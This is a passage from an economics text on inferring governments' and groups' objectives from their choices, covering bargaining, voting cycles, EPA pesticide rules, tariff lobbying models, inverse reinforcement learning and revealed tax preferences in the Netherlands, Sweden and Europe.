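Goods that only one partner uses can remove much of this ambiguity. If the analyst knows of one such good for each partner, the couple's spending on these goods helps reveal each partner's tastes. Chiappori and Ekeland (2009), in *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior*, prove that if there is at least one good that each member of a group doesn't consume, which can be a different good for each member, an analyst can nearly always work out the parts of the model needed to judge who gains and who loses.

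Another source of evidence is what economists call a distribution factor, a variable that affects the couple's choices only by changing who has power. It leaves their tastes and their joint budget alone. Chiappori and Ekeland describe several studies that use one:

- Chiappori, Fortin and Lacroix looked at divorce laws and at the ratio of men to women in the local marriage market. Where these favoured women, wives worked fewer hours for pay and husbands worked more.
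- Duflo studied an extension of South Africa's public pension to many black people whom it had not covered. A pension increases a household's budget, so the distribution factor is whether a man or a woman receives it. This made a considerable difference to the effect on children's health.
- Thomas, Contreras and Frankenberg found that in parts of Indonesia where spouses keep control of the wealth they bring to a marriage, the division of that wealth affected their children's health.

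If a couple had one fixed objective, it shouldn't matter which partner received the money. So these results are evidence against such an objective, provided that the households being compared don't differ in other ways.

For a government, the closest equivalent might be a change in the rules for choosing or counting votes. Suppose a court redraws a council's districts, cutting the north from seven of the ten seats to five. The residents, their needs and the budget stay the same, but the north's share of spending falls from 70% to 60%. With logarithmic utilities, the north's weight relative to the south's falls from 2.33 to 1.5. If nothing else changed, the loss of seats caused the fall. The remaining 1.5 could reflect a real concern for northerners, or power that seats don't measure, such as a northern chair's control of the agenda. This fits Chiappori and Ekeland's point about couples that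 changes in a weight are informative even when its level isn't.

Other candidates include the unexpected death of a committee chair, a lottery for committee seats, or a new rule that budgets need a two-thirds majority. An ordinary election is a poor candidate because it changes officeholders' values as well as each group's power. Extending the vote has a similar flaw if it happens because public attitudes have changed. Spending on any public goods that only one group uses, such as a fishing harbour, could also help to reveal what each group wants.

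This still depends on the bargain being efficient. Two people who live together have many chances to notice a wasteful arrangement and fix it, but a legislature with hundreds of members, some of whom will be gone after the next election, may not.

### When no weighted sum exists

Majority votes can be inconsistent even when every voter is consistent. Suppose three council members are choosing between an airport, a bridge and a canal. Each gets 2 points of utility from their favourite, 1 from their second choice and 0 from their last.

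| Member | Airport | Bridge | Canal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The airport beats the bridge by two votes to one, the bridge beats the canal, and the canal beats the airport. No objective can produce all three results, because it would have to rank the airport above itself. Weighting the members differently doesn't help. If their weights are *a*, *b* and *c*, a weighted sum matches the three results only if a + c > 2b, a + b > 2c, and b + c > 2a. Adding these inequalities gives 2(a + b + c) > 2(a + b + c), which is impossible.

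An analyst who saw only the final decision would not notice the cycle. If the council built the airport, a high weight on Ann would explain it. But the chair can get any of the three projects by choosing the order of the votes. To get the airport, the chair first puts the bridge against the canal, and then the winning bridge against the airport. To get the canal, the chair starts with the airport against the bridge. If a new chair preferred the canal, the apparent weights would shift towards Cat, although no member had changed their mind or gained a vote. In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that when policies differ in several respects and voters don't look ahead, a chair can usually lead them by a series of majority votes to almost any outcome, including one that they all like less than where they started.

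Legislatures can also reach outcomes that are bad for everyone without any such manipulation. Suppose three districts each want a road worth 10 to them. Each road costs 12, which the districts share equally. By custom, nobody opposes a road in a colleague's district. Each member asks for a road because it brings the district 10 and costs it 4. With all three roads, every district gets 10 and pays 12, so each is 2 worse off than with no roads. No weighted sum of the districts' well-being can explain this choice unless some weights are negative. An analyst who insisted on finding an objective might conclude that the legislature values roads for their own sake.

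The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle drew a broader conclusion from voting cycles and agenda control in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992). He argued that legislative intent is an oxymoron, because only individuals have intentions. On this view, Congress has no intent for a judge to discover when interpreting a statute. The members who vote for a bill may have different reasons, and another majority might have passed a different bill if the agenda had allowed it.

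That goes too far if it means that legislators can never share an aim. If every member wants fewer deaths on the roads, it makes sense to say that a speed limit serves that aim, even if the exact number came from a compromise. A disciplined party with a secure majority may also pursue much the same objective for years. But a consistent record isn't enough to show a shared objective, because stable procedures can also produce one. Shepsle had argued in 1979 that committees and rules about amendments can keep outcomes stable where simple majority voting would cycle. If a committee of members from farming districts writes every farm bill, and the other members can only accept or reject it, decades of generous subsidies may look like a national commitment to farmers. A better test of that commitment would be whether the subsidies survived after other members gained the right to amend the bill.

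## Measuring influence in pesticide rules and tariffs

Influence is easier to separate from values when there is a record of who tried to sway each decision. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps such a record for pesticides. When it proposes to ban a pesticide or keep it on the market, anyone can comment, and the EPA publishes the commenters' names with its final decision.

### What the EPA would pay to prevent a case of cancer

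Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992), in *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, studied 19 food-crop pesticides that cause cancer in laboratory animals and that went through an EPA review between 1975 and 1989. The EPA decides separately for each crop, so there were 245 decisions, and 39% of them were bans. The law required the EPA to weigh a pesticide's risks against its economic benefits. In the model, the EPA bans a pesticide on a crop if:

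a·R + b·B + c·X + u ≥ 0

R stands for the risks, B for the money growers would lose in the first year of a ban, X for who commented, and u for everything not in the files. Larger losses make a ban less likely, so b is negative. The ratio −a/b is the loss the EPA would accept to prevent one case of cancer.

This came to about $35 million in 1986 dollars for applicators, the workers who spray the pesticide, but only $60,000 for consumers, who eat traces of it in food. Cropper and colleagues suggest that the EPA cared more about applicators because each of them faced a much larger risk. The median applicator's lifetime risk was 1 in 100,000, compared with 2.3 in 100 million for consumers. Applicators are also easier to identify than the whole population of the United States.

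Beliefs could explain some of the gap too. The EPA's estimates for consumers assumed that farmers sprayed every acre of the crop and that all of it carried the maximum legal residue. Officials knew this exaggerated the danger. If they privately divided the estimates by 100, they were accepting losses of $6 million, not $60,000, for each case they expected to prevent.

The $35 million figure is also uncertain. The EPA rarely reported how many applicators were exposed, so Cropper and colleagues assumed 10,000, although they say elsewhere that the number ranged from a few dozen to a few thousand, depending on the crop. With 1,000 applicators, the same calculation gives $355 million. Even with 10,000, the margin of error runs from about zero to more than $70 million.

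### Comments as pressure and as information

*An Analysis of EPA Pesticide Regulation*, in the magazine *Resources* (1991), reports that a comment from an environmental group raised the chance of a ban by 49 percentage points. Comments from growers' organisations lowered the chance by 27 points, and comments from academics, who mostly sided with growers or manufacturers, lowered it by 19. An extra $1 million in growers' losses lowered it by about one point. Very roughly, a comment from growers had the same effect as $27 million in extra losses, or three times the average loss.

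Some of this influence may come from the information in comments rather than from political pressure. Growers commented more often when a ban would cost them more, and environmental groups when a pesticide endangered marine life. A comment might also tell officials something new, such as that the usual substitute doesn't work in wet soil. In a related article, Cropper, Evans and colleagues point out that, if the process works properly, the EPA should reverse a proposal only because of information in the comments or new estimates of risks and benefits. The EPA often changed its proposals. It proposed to ban one of the 12 uses of the pesticide DBCP and ended up banning all 12. It proposed to ban all 65 uses of another, captan, and banned 44. We can't tell from the decisions alone whether officials learnt something or gave in.

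A group's silence is also hard to interpret. Environmental groups commented on none of the 75 decisions proposed while Anne Burford ran the EPA. Many considered Burford, who was appointed by President Reagan, unsympathetic to these groups. Growers' organisations, by contrast, made half of all their comments during her two years in charge. The environmental groups presumably cared as much as before but expected to be ignored.

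Adding the comments to the model hardly changed the value of preventing a case among applicators, which was $32 million without them and $39 million with them. The figure could still reflect influence, because comparing decisions can detect only influence that varies between them. Manufacturers commented on almost every decision, so Cropper and colleagues couldn't estimate the effect of those comments. Suppose that constant pressure from manufacturers led the EPA to count every dollar of growers' losses twice. An agency that valued preventing a case at $70 million would then make the same decisions as one under no pressure that valued it at $35 million.

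The value for consumers may have changed later. *An analysis of regulatory decisions on food-use pesticides*, a University of Maryland study of 2,722 decisions under a later law, found that risks from food did influence the EPA's actions to reduce exposure. Officials may have come to care more about consumers, or they may simply have followed the new law.

### Protection for sale

Economists who study tariffs have gone further and modelled the trade between money and policy. In 1994, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman published a model called "Protection for Sale", in which owners in some industries form lobbies and offer the government contributions in return for protection from imports. The government maximises:

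β·W + (1 − β)·C

W is the general welfare and C is the total of the contributions. A tariff on steel helps steelmakers but costs the country as a whole more than they gain, so their lobby has to pay enough to make up for the loss of welfare. The tariff *t* on an industry's imports then satisfies:

t / (1 + t) = (I − α) / (β/(1 − β) + α) · z/e

*I* is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it doesn't, and *α* is the share of the population that some lobby represents. *z* is the ratio of domestic output to imports. When *z* is high, a higher price earns the owners a lot on their large output and costs the country little on its few imports. The elasticity *e* measures how sharply imports fall when their price rises. When *e* is high, a tariff does more damage, so the government grants less protection.

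Suppose half the population belongs to a lobby and z/e is 1. An industry with a lobby then gets a tariff of 50% if the government values contributions as much as welfare (β = 0.5), but only about 1% if β is 0.98.

Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, estimated β for the United States in 1983. They used quotas, anti-dumping duties and other non-tariff barriers because countries negotiate tariffs with one another, which the model leaves out. They estimated β at 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 0.99, so the government would give up a dollar of welfare only for about $49 in contributions. An earlier draft (Goldberg and Maggi, 1997) put this figure between $50 and $88.

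Gawande and Bandyopadhyay (2000), in *Is Protection for Sale?*, also found, using American data, that the government put a very high weight on welfare. These results puzzled economists because they implied that the government placed little value on lobbies' contributions, even though the pattern of protection fitted the theory. Industries with lobbies differed from the others in roughly the way the theory predicts, and Goldberg and Maggi could reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare.

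Part of the answer may be how Goldberg and Maggi measured protection. They used the share of an industry's imports that faced any barrier, which averaged 13%. For cars it was 7%, although Goldberg had estimated in earlier work that limits on Japanese cars had the effect of a 60% tariff. When they assumed that true protection was two or three times the measured share, the weight on welfare fell. Every industry in their data also made contributions, perhaps for reasons unrelated to trade, so they counted an industry as having an organised lobby only if it gave more than a certain amount.

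### How much depends on the form of bargaining

In Grossman and Helpman's version, each lobby offers the government a list of payments for different policies. Goldberg and Maggi replaced this with Nash bargaining and got the same tariffs. Both procedures lead to the tariffs that maximise the combined gains of the government and the lobbies, and differ only in how much the lobbies pay. The estimate of β is therefore the same under either procedure, but an analyst can't tell from the tariffs which one took place.

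Those combined gains are also the same as a weighted sum of everyone's well-being, in which the well-being of people with a lobby counts 1/β times as much as that of others. With β at 0.98, it counts about 2% more. A government that took no money but cared slightly more about steelmakers than about other people would therefore set the same tariffs.

Other accounts of politics fit the low trade barriers without assuming a government that cares so much about welfare. Gawande, Pinto and Pinto (2025), in *Heterogeneous Districts, Interests, and Trade Policy*, replace the single government with members of Congress who bargain on behalf of their districts. Members whose districts depend on exports have a reason to keep American tariffs low, so that foreign markets stay open. Using data from 2002, they find that exporters' interests counted for as much as those of owners in all the industries that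 compete with imports. On this account, tariffs were low because exporters opposed the protection that those owners wanted.

A good fit may not even be evidence that anyone was selling protection. Economists including Kala Krishna simulated a country in which industries with lobbies get quotas whenever imports surge, a simple rule of thumb that involves no bargain. When they estimated the "Protection for Sale" equation on the simulated data, the results were still consistent with the theory.

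### American tariffs in 2017

Researchers can also estimate the weights without choosing a theory of politics. *Why is Trade Not Free?* (Rodrigo Adão, John Sturm Becko, Arnaud Costinot and Dave Donaldson, 2025) does this for the United States in 2017, before the trade war with China. It assumes only that the tariffs were an efficient deal among Americans, given the policies available. If so, the tariffs maximise some weighted sum of people's well-being.

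Suppose that each extra dollar of imported shirts moves 10 cents of income from garment workers to everyone else, and that the tariff on a dollar's worth of shirts is 5 cents. Buyers would pay up to 5 cents more for the last shirts the tariff keeps out than foreign makers would charge. So the country gives up 5 cents to preserve 10 cents of garment workers' income. This is only just worthwhile if a dollar counts 50 percent more when it goes to a garment worker than to anyone else.

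In the general formula, the tariff on good *g* is:

t_g = −Σ β(n) · (effect of more imports of *g* on person *n*'s real earnings, compared with the average) + other motives

Here β(n) is the value of giving person *n* an extra dollar, and is unrelated to the β in "Protection for Sale". Adão and colleagues used a model of the American economy to calculate how tariffs affect workers in each state and sector, and checked its predictions against what happened to those workers in the trade war that began in 2018. They then found the weights β(n) that best explained the tariffs on thousands of products. The main other motive for tariffs is to lower the world price of imports, which a large country can do by taxing them. They control for this motive and assume that any others, such as reducing pollution, are unrelated to who gains from protection.

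Favouring some Americans over others accounted for 32% of the variation in tariffs, with 29 percentage points coming from differences between sectors and 3 from differences between states. An extra dollar for workers in clothing, vehicles and metals, the three most favoured sectors, carried 138% more weight than the national average, while an extra dollar in Florida, Vermont and Wyoming, the three most favoured states, carried 7.5% more. Compared with tariffs based on equal weights, the actual tariffs raised real earnings by at least $2,814 for the 1% of people who gained most from this favouritism and lowered them by at least $624 for the 10% who did worst.

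The 138% is far above the 2% implied by Goldberg and Maggi's estimate. The two studies cover different years and different kinds of barrier, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the gap shows how much the result can depend on the method.

Adão and colleagues then compared explanations for the weights. Whether an industry lobbied accounted for about a fifth of the variation. People in swing states, which can decide presidential elections, did not get significantly higher weights. Influence therefore seems to be part of why some sectors did well. Other reasons might include sympathy for low-paid garment workers, or tariffs that nobody has revisited for decades. Adão and colleagues accept that they can't predict how the weights would change if, for example, Congress limited campaign contributions, because they don't have a model of politics.

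### What countries' tariffs imply about foreigners

The same team then studied how much countries value one another. *A World Trading System For Whom?* (Adão, Becko and colleagues, 2025) examines 2001 tariffs on 5,113 products among 28 trading partners, counting the European Union as one partner and grouping the smaller economies as another.

A selfish country would tax imports to push down the prices it pays foreigners. In the study's model, the median tariff that would do this best is 45%. Actual tariffs were usually much lower, and Adão and colleagues treat the gap as a sign of how much weight a country puts on foreigners' income. In the simplest case, where other countries have no tariffs and it gives all foreigners the same weight β, its best tariff is:

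t = (1 − β) · selfish tariff

A country that places a weight of 0 on its trading partner charges the full 45% tariff. At a weight of 0.75 it charges about 11%, and at 1 it chooses free trade. To estimate a separate weight for each pair of countries, Adão and colleagues look at which goods have low tariffs. If Japan sets low tariffs on the goods that matter most to Brazil, they estimate that Japan places a high weight on Brazil.

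The average weight was 0.75, so a typical country acted as though a dollar for foreigners was worth 25% less than a dollar for its own residents. The lowest weights were India's on Thailand (0.23) and China (0.24). Countries that gave others high weights also received high weights, with a correlation of 0.82. This reciprocity is much harder to see in the tariffs themselves, where the correlation is only 0.20. The average weight rose to about 0.88 by 2019.

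Adão and colleagues also tested whether the tariffs were efficient for the world as a whole. If they were, all other countries would trade off any two countries' incomes at the same rate. Suppose that Brazil's tariffs imply that $100 for Japan is worth $90 for the United States, while Canada's imply that it is worth only $60. Brazil could then adjust its tariffs at no cost to itself so that Japan lost $100 and the United States gained $90. Canada could do the opposite, so that Japan gained $125 and the United States lost $75. Together, these changes would leave Japan $25 and the United States $15 better off. They found many such differences in the data and firmly rejected efficiency.

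These three patterns held in all nine alternative versions of the analysis, although the average weight ranged from 0.57 to 0.86. The weight was higher in versions that gave countries more power over world prices, because countries then seemed to be passing up a larger gain. An analyst who overestimates that power, or how well governments understand it, will therefore overestimate governments' generosity. A finance minister who believes that the country's tariffs don't affect world prices has no reason to charge the selfish tariff, even if the minister doesn't care about foreigners.

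### Goodwill, rules and threats

Adão and colleagues call this pattern "as-if altruism", because a country may have reasons other than kindness to act as though it values foreigners' income. They prove that at least three kinds of motive lead to the same formula.

The country may really care about foreigners, in which case it maximises its own well-being plus a weighted sum of theirs.

A country that chooses free trade may be selfish but follow a trade rule. Under one version of the principle of reciprocity, which the economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger analysed in 1999, a country may change its tariffs only if its imports and exports change by equal amounts when valued at the old world prices. Its trade must also balance at the new prices. Both conditions can hold only if the price changes, taken together, neither help nor hurt the country. It then can't gain by pushing down the prices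 it pays, which was its only reason for taxing imports. Free trade becomes one of its best choices, as it would be for a country that valued a foreigner's dollar as much as its own.

Or it may be selfish and afraid of retaliation. Suppose other countries retaliate only when a change in its tariffs affects their well-being. The country can then make any change that leaves them exactly as well off as before, so it will already have made every such change that benefits it. Its tariffs must therefore maximise its own well-being, *u*, subject to leaving each partner *i* at its present level, ūᵢ. Economists solve such a problem by maximising:

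u + Σ λᵢ · (uᵢ − ūᵢ)

The present levels are fixed, so this is the same as maximising *u* + Σ λᵢ·uᵢ, the altruist's objective. Here λᵢ is the shadow price of the threat from partner *i*, which is how much the country would gain if it could leave that partner one unit worse off without being punished.

The same tariff can reflect a country's values or the constraints on it, as an invented example shows. A tariff of *t* per cent earns a country 40t − t² million dollars and costs its only partner 40t million. An unconstrained selfish country charges 20%. A country that values each dollar its partner loses at 75 cents charges 5%. A selfish country also charges 5% if a treaty sets that as the maximum, or if the partner will retaliate against losses of more than $200 million. In both cases, a slightly higher tariff would earn the country $30 for every $40 the partner lost, so the measured weight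 on the partner's losses is again 0.75.

| Why the tariff is 5% | Tariff now | If the treaty lapses | If the partner can no longer retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Treaty | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Threat | 5% | 5% | 20% |

An analyst who knows only the weight can still work out which countries the present tariffs favour and whether other tariffs would benefit everyone. Adão and colleagues note that the set of efficient outcomes is the same whether the altruism is real or not. The analyst can also calculate the effect of changing the weights. Adão and colleagues did this for one country at a time, setting to zero the weights it placed on the others and the weights they placed on it. Every country lost, and the median loss was 1.9% of real income. But the analyst can't tell from the weight alone whether a country's weights on the others would drop to zero once the rules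 lapsed, because that depends on why the country had been holding back.

Some evidence suggests that formal rules are not the main reason for reciprocity. Reciprocity was almost as strong after controlling for World Trade Organization (WTO) membership and trade agreements between the countries, though the weight was about 0.10 higher between countries with such an agreement. The results also barely changed when Adão and colleagues treated the WTO's rule against favouring some members over others as binding. The remaining explanations are informal threats and goodwill. A correlation between two countries' weights can't distinguish them, because people both fear punishment and return kindness.

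The method assumes that a country uses the same weights for every product, which does not fit every negotiation. If a country settles its steel tariffs with Korea and its wine tariffs with Australia, it may use different weights for the two goods. The method would then combine the two deals into a single set of weights that applied to neither.

### The American tariffs of 2025 and 2026

The data in the global study end in 2019, so its estimates don't cover the tariffs of President Trump's second term. The study does examine an argument for those tariffs, that the trading system is rigged against the United States. In 2001, about two-thirds of the weights countries gave to others were lower than the weight they gave the United States. But the United States gave more than it received. Its average tariff was 2.3%, while American goods faced an average of 4.5%.

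Adão and colleagues also simulate an extreme success for the United States, in which it gives foreigners no weight, while every other country values American income as much as its own and ignores everyone else's. American real income would rise by 0.8% in this case, but it would fall by 17.8% if other countries responded by cutting off all trade with the United States. These figures don't measure how likely other countries are to give in.

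If the weights were estimated again from the recent tariffs, the United States would probably appear to put less weight on foreigners. American leaders may care less about them, feel less bound by trade rules, or expect less retaliation. The cause may also be domestic. Gawande and colleagues attribute the backlash against free trade to the decline of American manufacturing exports, which left exporters with less influence in Congress. If they are right, tariffs could rise without any change in how Americans feel about foreigners.

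Recent deals would complicate the estimates further, because some exchange tariff cuts for other concessions. In December 2025, for example, the United States agreed to exempt British medicines from tariffs, and Britain agreed to pay more for new drugs in return. An analyst who looked only at tariffs would see the American exemption as generosity.

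## What comparing institutions can and cannot settle

A single top tax rate can't show both how much a government values top earners' money and how strongly it expects them to respond to tax. Each country has its own beliefs, constraints and balance of power, so collecting rates from more countries helps only if the analyst can assume that something is the same in all of them, or knows by how much it differs.

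### Counting the unknowns

In the top-rate formula, the analyst can measure the rate, τ, and the shape of the top of the income distribution, *a*. The unknowns are the weight on top earners, *g*, and the elasticity that the government believes in, *e*. To keep the algebra short, let R stand for a·τ/(1 − τ). The formula then becomes:

1 − g = R · e

A single country gives one equation with two unknowns. Comparing ten countries gives ten equations, and the number of unknowns depends on what they have in common.

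| Assumption about the ten countries | Equations | Unknowns | Can the analyst find *g*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has its own *g* and its own *e* | 10 | 20 | No |
| All share *g*, and each has its own *e* | 10 | 11 | No |
| All share *g*, and the analyst knows how far apart their *e*s are | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| All share *g* and *e* | 10 | 2 | No, only the ratio (1 − g)/e |

Comparing two countries with the same *g* and *e* is less useful than comparing two with a known difference in *g* or *e*. Suppose country A has a top rate of 42.5% and an *a* of 1.5, so R is 1.11. Country B has the same *g* and *e*, but its top incomes thin out faster, with an *a* of 2. R must also be 1.11 in B, so the model predicts a top rate of 35.7%. If B does charge 35.7%, the prediction is correct, but the analyst learns nothing new about *g* or *e*, because the model gives the same rate for a weight of 0.72 with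 an elasticity of 0.25 as for a weight of 0.45 with an elasticity of 0.50. If B charges 45%, at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the two rates don't show which.

Now suppose that both countries have an *a* of 1.5 and the same *g*, but the analyst knows that B's government believes in an elasticity 0.10 higher than A's. A charges 42.5% and B charges 34.6%, which makes R 1.109 in A and 0.794 in B:

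1 − g = 1.109 · e

1 − g = 0.794 · (e + 0.10)

Setting the right-hand sides equal gives 0.315 · *e* = 0.0794, so *e* is about 0.25 in country A and *g* is about 0.72 in both.

The answer depends on the figure of 0.10 for the difference in beliefs. If the true difference is 0.05, *e* is 0.13 and *g* is 0.86. If it is 0.20, *e* is 0.50 and *g* is 0.44. Small errors in the tax rates also change the answer. If the analyst had put B's rate at 36%, *e* would have been 0.32 and *g* would have been 0.65.

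The same two rates also fit governments that agree about the elasticity but place different weights on top earners. If both believe the elasticity is 0.25, A's weight is 0.72 and B's is 1 − 0.794 × 0.25, or 0.80. If they agree on the elasticity but the analyst doesn't know its value, the analyst can't calculate the weights. But A's weight falls short of 1 by 1.4 times as much as B's whatever the elasticity is, so the analyst can still say that A values its top earners less. That conclusion fails if B believes the elasticity is at least 1.4 times what A believes it is.

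### Two councils with the same reward

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Rolland and colleagues, shows exactly how different two decision-makers must be for an analyst to infer the reward they share, if the analyst knows each one's discount factor and transitions.

The council that repairs its clinic shows how a second decision-maker can help. It counts next year's points at half the value of this year's. In about 88% of years it leaves a sound clinic alone and repairs a worn or shut one, which means that its usual action is better by 2 points. Suppose a neighbouring council has the same reward and the same kind of building but ignores the future completely. It leaves its clinic alone in 98% of years, whatever the condition. That implies a gap of 4 points, and since this council doesn't look ahead, the 4 points must be the immediate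 cost of repairs. The analyst can now work out what the first council expects from the future:

- With a sound clinic, leaving it alone saves 4 points, but the council prefers this by only 2. The missing 2 points must be half the difference between having a sound clinic next year and having a worn one, so a sound clinic is worth 4 points more.
- With a worn clinic, the council prefers repairs by 2 points even though they cost 4. The future must contribute 6 points, which is half the difference between a sound clinic and a shut one, so a sound clinic is worth 12 points more.

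The analyst can use these numbers to recover every reward up to a constant. A year with a sound clinic earns 2 points more than a year with a worn one and 10 more than a year with a shut one, as in the original reward.

The general method is to write an equation for each state and action that sets the reward inferred from one decision-maker equal to the reward inferred from the other. For the clinic, this gives six equations in six unknowns, which are the values of the three conditions to each council. The rank of such a system is the number of equations left after dropping any that the others imply. Rolland and colleagues prove that the analyst can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is one less than twice the number of states, which is five here. No comparison can determine the constant, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes behaviour.

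Comparing two different environments may still not settle what the councils value. Suppose the second council looks ahead just as the first does, but has the better roof that stops a worn clinic from shutting. It will usually leave a worn clinic alone, so the analyst sees new behaviour and can reject many candidates. But the rank is only four, and one reward that still fits both councils makes repairs free and gives 8 points for a worn clinic, 2 for a sound one and none for a shut one. The analyst therefore still doesn't know whether the councils prefer a sound clinic or a worn one.

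In other environments, the analyst can't fully determine decision-makers' objectives, however many of them they observe. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens whenever the state includes an exogenous variable, one that depends only on its own past, such as the weather. A council may like or dislike rainy years, but it can't change the rain, so that preference never affects what it does, and comparing councils in wet and dry regions doesn't reveal it.

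This ambiguity may not matter for prediction. Rolland and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid while a random wind pushed it about. They couldn't recover its reward, but after observing agents under four different wind patterns, they could work out the best behaviour under a new one. They also simulated a firm that invests while its productivity rises and falls for reasons outside its control. Their system of equations had a rank of 552, and they needed 799 to recover the firm's reward. When they assumed that the firm cared only about a weighted sum of its sales, remaining capital and investment, they recovered the three weights exactly. To do the same for a ministry, an analyst would need a similarly complete list of what it might care about, and would have to defend leaving everything else out.

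The condition is also sensitive to errors in the analyst's beliefs about the environments. Two councils with identical roofs could appear to satisfy it if the analyst misestimates one roof's decay slightly. Rolland and colleagues therefore derive a stricter version for estimated transitions, which requires the environments to differ by more than the estimation errors could explain.

### When the observer chooses the situations

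An observer who can choose the situations can learn much more about what a person wants. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person whose private reward stays the same across a series of tasks. Each task adds its own known reward, and the observer sees what the person does.

An observer who controls the tasks can estimate values by repeatedly narrowing a range. Suppose a ministry wants to know how much a council values keeping its library open, and thinks the answer is between nothing and £100,000 a year. It offers the council £50,000 a year to close the library. If the council refuses, the answer is above £50,000, and the ministry next offers £75,000. Each offer halves the range, so after seven offers the ministry knows the answer to within £1,000, measured in pounds because the offers are in pounds. Amin and colleagues prove that an observer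 can narrow down the rewards of all the states at once in this way, so the number of tasks depends on the accuracy required and not on the number of states.

An observer reading old records usually can't choose the tasks, and so has no guarantee of finding the reward. If the same task keeps coming up, the observer can copy what the person did last time and never learn why. An unfamiliar task may lead to a mistake, but each mistake rules out some candidate rewards. With *d* unknown rewards and an accuracy of ε, an algorithm can keep the number of mistakes to the order of d² log(d/ε), whatever the sequence of tasks.

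Between these extremes, the observer may be able to set the payments but not the environment, as is often the case for ministries that offer grants. Amin and colleagues show that the method can still work if the available choices lead to sufficiently varied outcomes. If every choice leads to the same outcome, no payment will reveal anything. They also assume that the person responds to each task on its merits, whereas a council that guessed what the ministry was doing might refuse £50,000 in the hope of a better offer.

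### Dutch parties and a shared model

Nobody has run such an experiment on a national tax system, but the Netherlands has an unusually good substitute. Since 1986, the official, non-partisan CPB Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis has calculated the effects of party programmes before each national election. The parties volunteer detailed proposals, quote the results in debates, and later use them in coalition talks.

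Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, applied the inverse-optimum method to the 2002 programmes of four parties: the Socialist Party, Labour, the Christian Democrats and the conservative-liberal VVD. The parties faced the same population and existing taxes. Jacobs and colleagues could also use the elasticities from the CPB's model, where the elasticity of earnings among people with jobs averaged about 0.2. If the parties accepted those figures, differences in their proposed taxes should come from differences in their weights.

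As expected, the left-wing parties gave more weight to the poor and less to the rich than the right-wing parties did. The Socialists proposed a 72% rate on income above about €213,000, while the VVD wanted to cut the top rate by three percentage points. But all four parties gave middle earners more weight than the poor and gave the rich a weight close to zero. The parties' weights were also close to one another and to those implied by the existing system.

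This comparison relies on the parties believing the CPB's elasticities. Jacobs and colleagues report that the parties seem to disagree little about these, but acknowledge that some may privately expect stronger or weaker responses to taxes. A party might accept the official figures only because it can't take part otherwise. If the VVD expected a stronger response than the Socialists did, some of the difference between their weights would reflect their different beliefs.

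An error common to all four parties would matter less. In a simplified version of the formula that Jacobs and colleagues use, every weight's distance from 1 is proportional to the elasticity, so changing a shared elasticity moves all the weights closer to 1 or further from it without changing their order. Consistent with this, the weights in their checks still rose from the poor to the middle under every change in the elasticities, although the slightly negative weights at the top would disappear if top earners responded less.

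Even with beliefs held constant, the weights may reflect more than values. Jacobs and colleagues call them "political weights" because parties also want votes and a place in government.

### Sweden over four decades

Comparing a country with its own past keeps more of its circumstances constant than comparing it with a neighbour. *Political preferences for redistribution in Sweden* (Bastani and Lundberg, 2017) tracks Sweden from 1971 to 2012, using tax records for about 300,000 people. It counts value-added tax and employers' contributions as well as income tax, which puts the top rate at 91% in 1982.

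If the elasticity was 0.2 in every year, the weight on top earners was always negative. It fell as low as −6 when taxes were very high and settled just above −1 from the early 1990s. In that case, Sweden could have raised more money by taxing its top earners less.

The weight looks stable for the last twenty years of the period only because the assumed elasticity is constant. Swedish governments commission reports on how people respond to taxes, so Bastani and Lundberg could look up what officials said they believed. The committee that prepared the tax reform of 1990–91 favoured an elasticity of 0.25 to 0.3. In 2009, the finance ministry used figures between 0.05 and 0.15. A weight of about −1 at an elasticity of 0.2 means that R is about 10. With the official figures in place of 0.2, the weight rises sharply, from between −2 and −1.5 at the time of the reform to between −0.5 and 0.5 in 2009.

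The official figures may understate what ministers expected in 2009, because they cover hours of work but not tax avoidance. Ministers may also choose figures to suit their policies, as Bastani and Lundberg acknowledge. But the calculation shows how much a trend in values can depend on an assumption about beliefs.

Changes in the makeup of the population can also look like changes in values. Bastani and Lundberg scale the weights so that the average over everyone is 1. If 80% of people are in work and their average weight is 0.7, the other 20% must have an average weight of 2.2. If a recession cuts the share in work to 70% and their average weight stays at 0.7, the average weight on people without work falls to 1.7. In Sweden, this weight moved between 1.6 and 3.3 while benefit levels stayed fairly steady. Bastani and Lundberg attribute the movement mainly to tax reforms and changes in how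 many people were working.

### Europe and the United States

Comparisons between countries must account for larger differences. Bargain, Dolls and colleagues (2011), in *Tax-Benefit Systems in Europe and the US*, asked whether countries redistribute differently because they have different social preferences or because redistribution costs more in some of them. They estimated labour supply responses in 17 European Union countries and the United States instead of assuming one elasticity for everybody, then inferred the weights from each country's taxes and benefits.

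These estimates still measure actual responses, not the ones the government expected, so a government that underestimated the response would look more eager to redistribute than it was.

Bargain, Dolls and colleagues later studied the same countries in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences in Europe and the US* (2014). They found that the weights mostly passed basic consistency checks, except for the treatment of the working poor in countries with traditional basic benefits. They note that recent reforms in continental and Nordic Europe have tended to favour this group. Those governments may have come to care more about low-paid workers, or learnt that benefits were discouraging people from taking low-paid jobs. The inferred weights also differed from the preferences people stated in surveys.

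For Sweden, Bastani and Lundberg found a negative weight on top earners, while related work by Bargain and colleagues found a positive one. Bastani and Lundberg suggest the results may differ because Bargain and colleagues estimated a low elasticity for the top fifth of earners, left out taxes on consumption, and studied the top fifth as a whole instead of the very top. A ranking of 18 countries means little unless the same method produced every entry, since two teams can disagree about even the sign of one country's weight.

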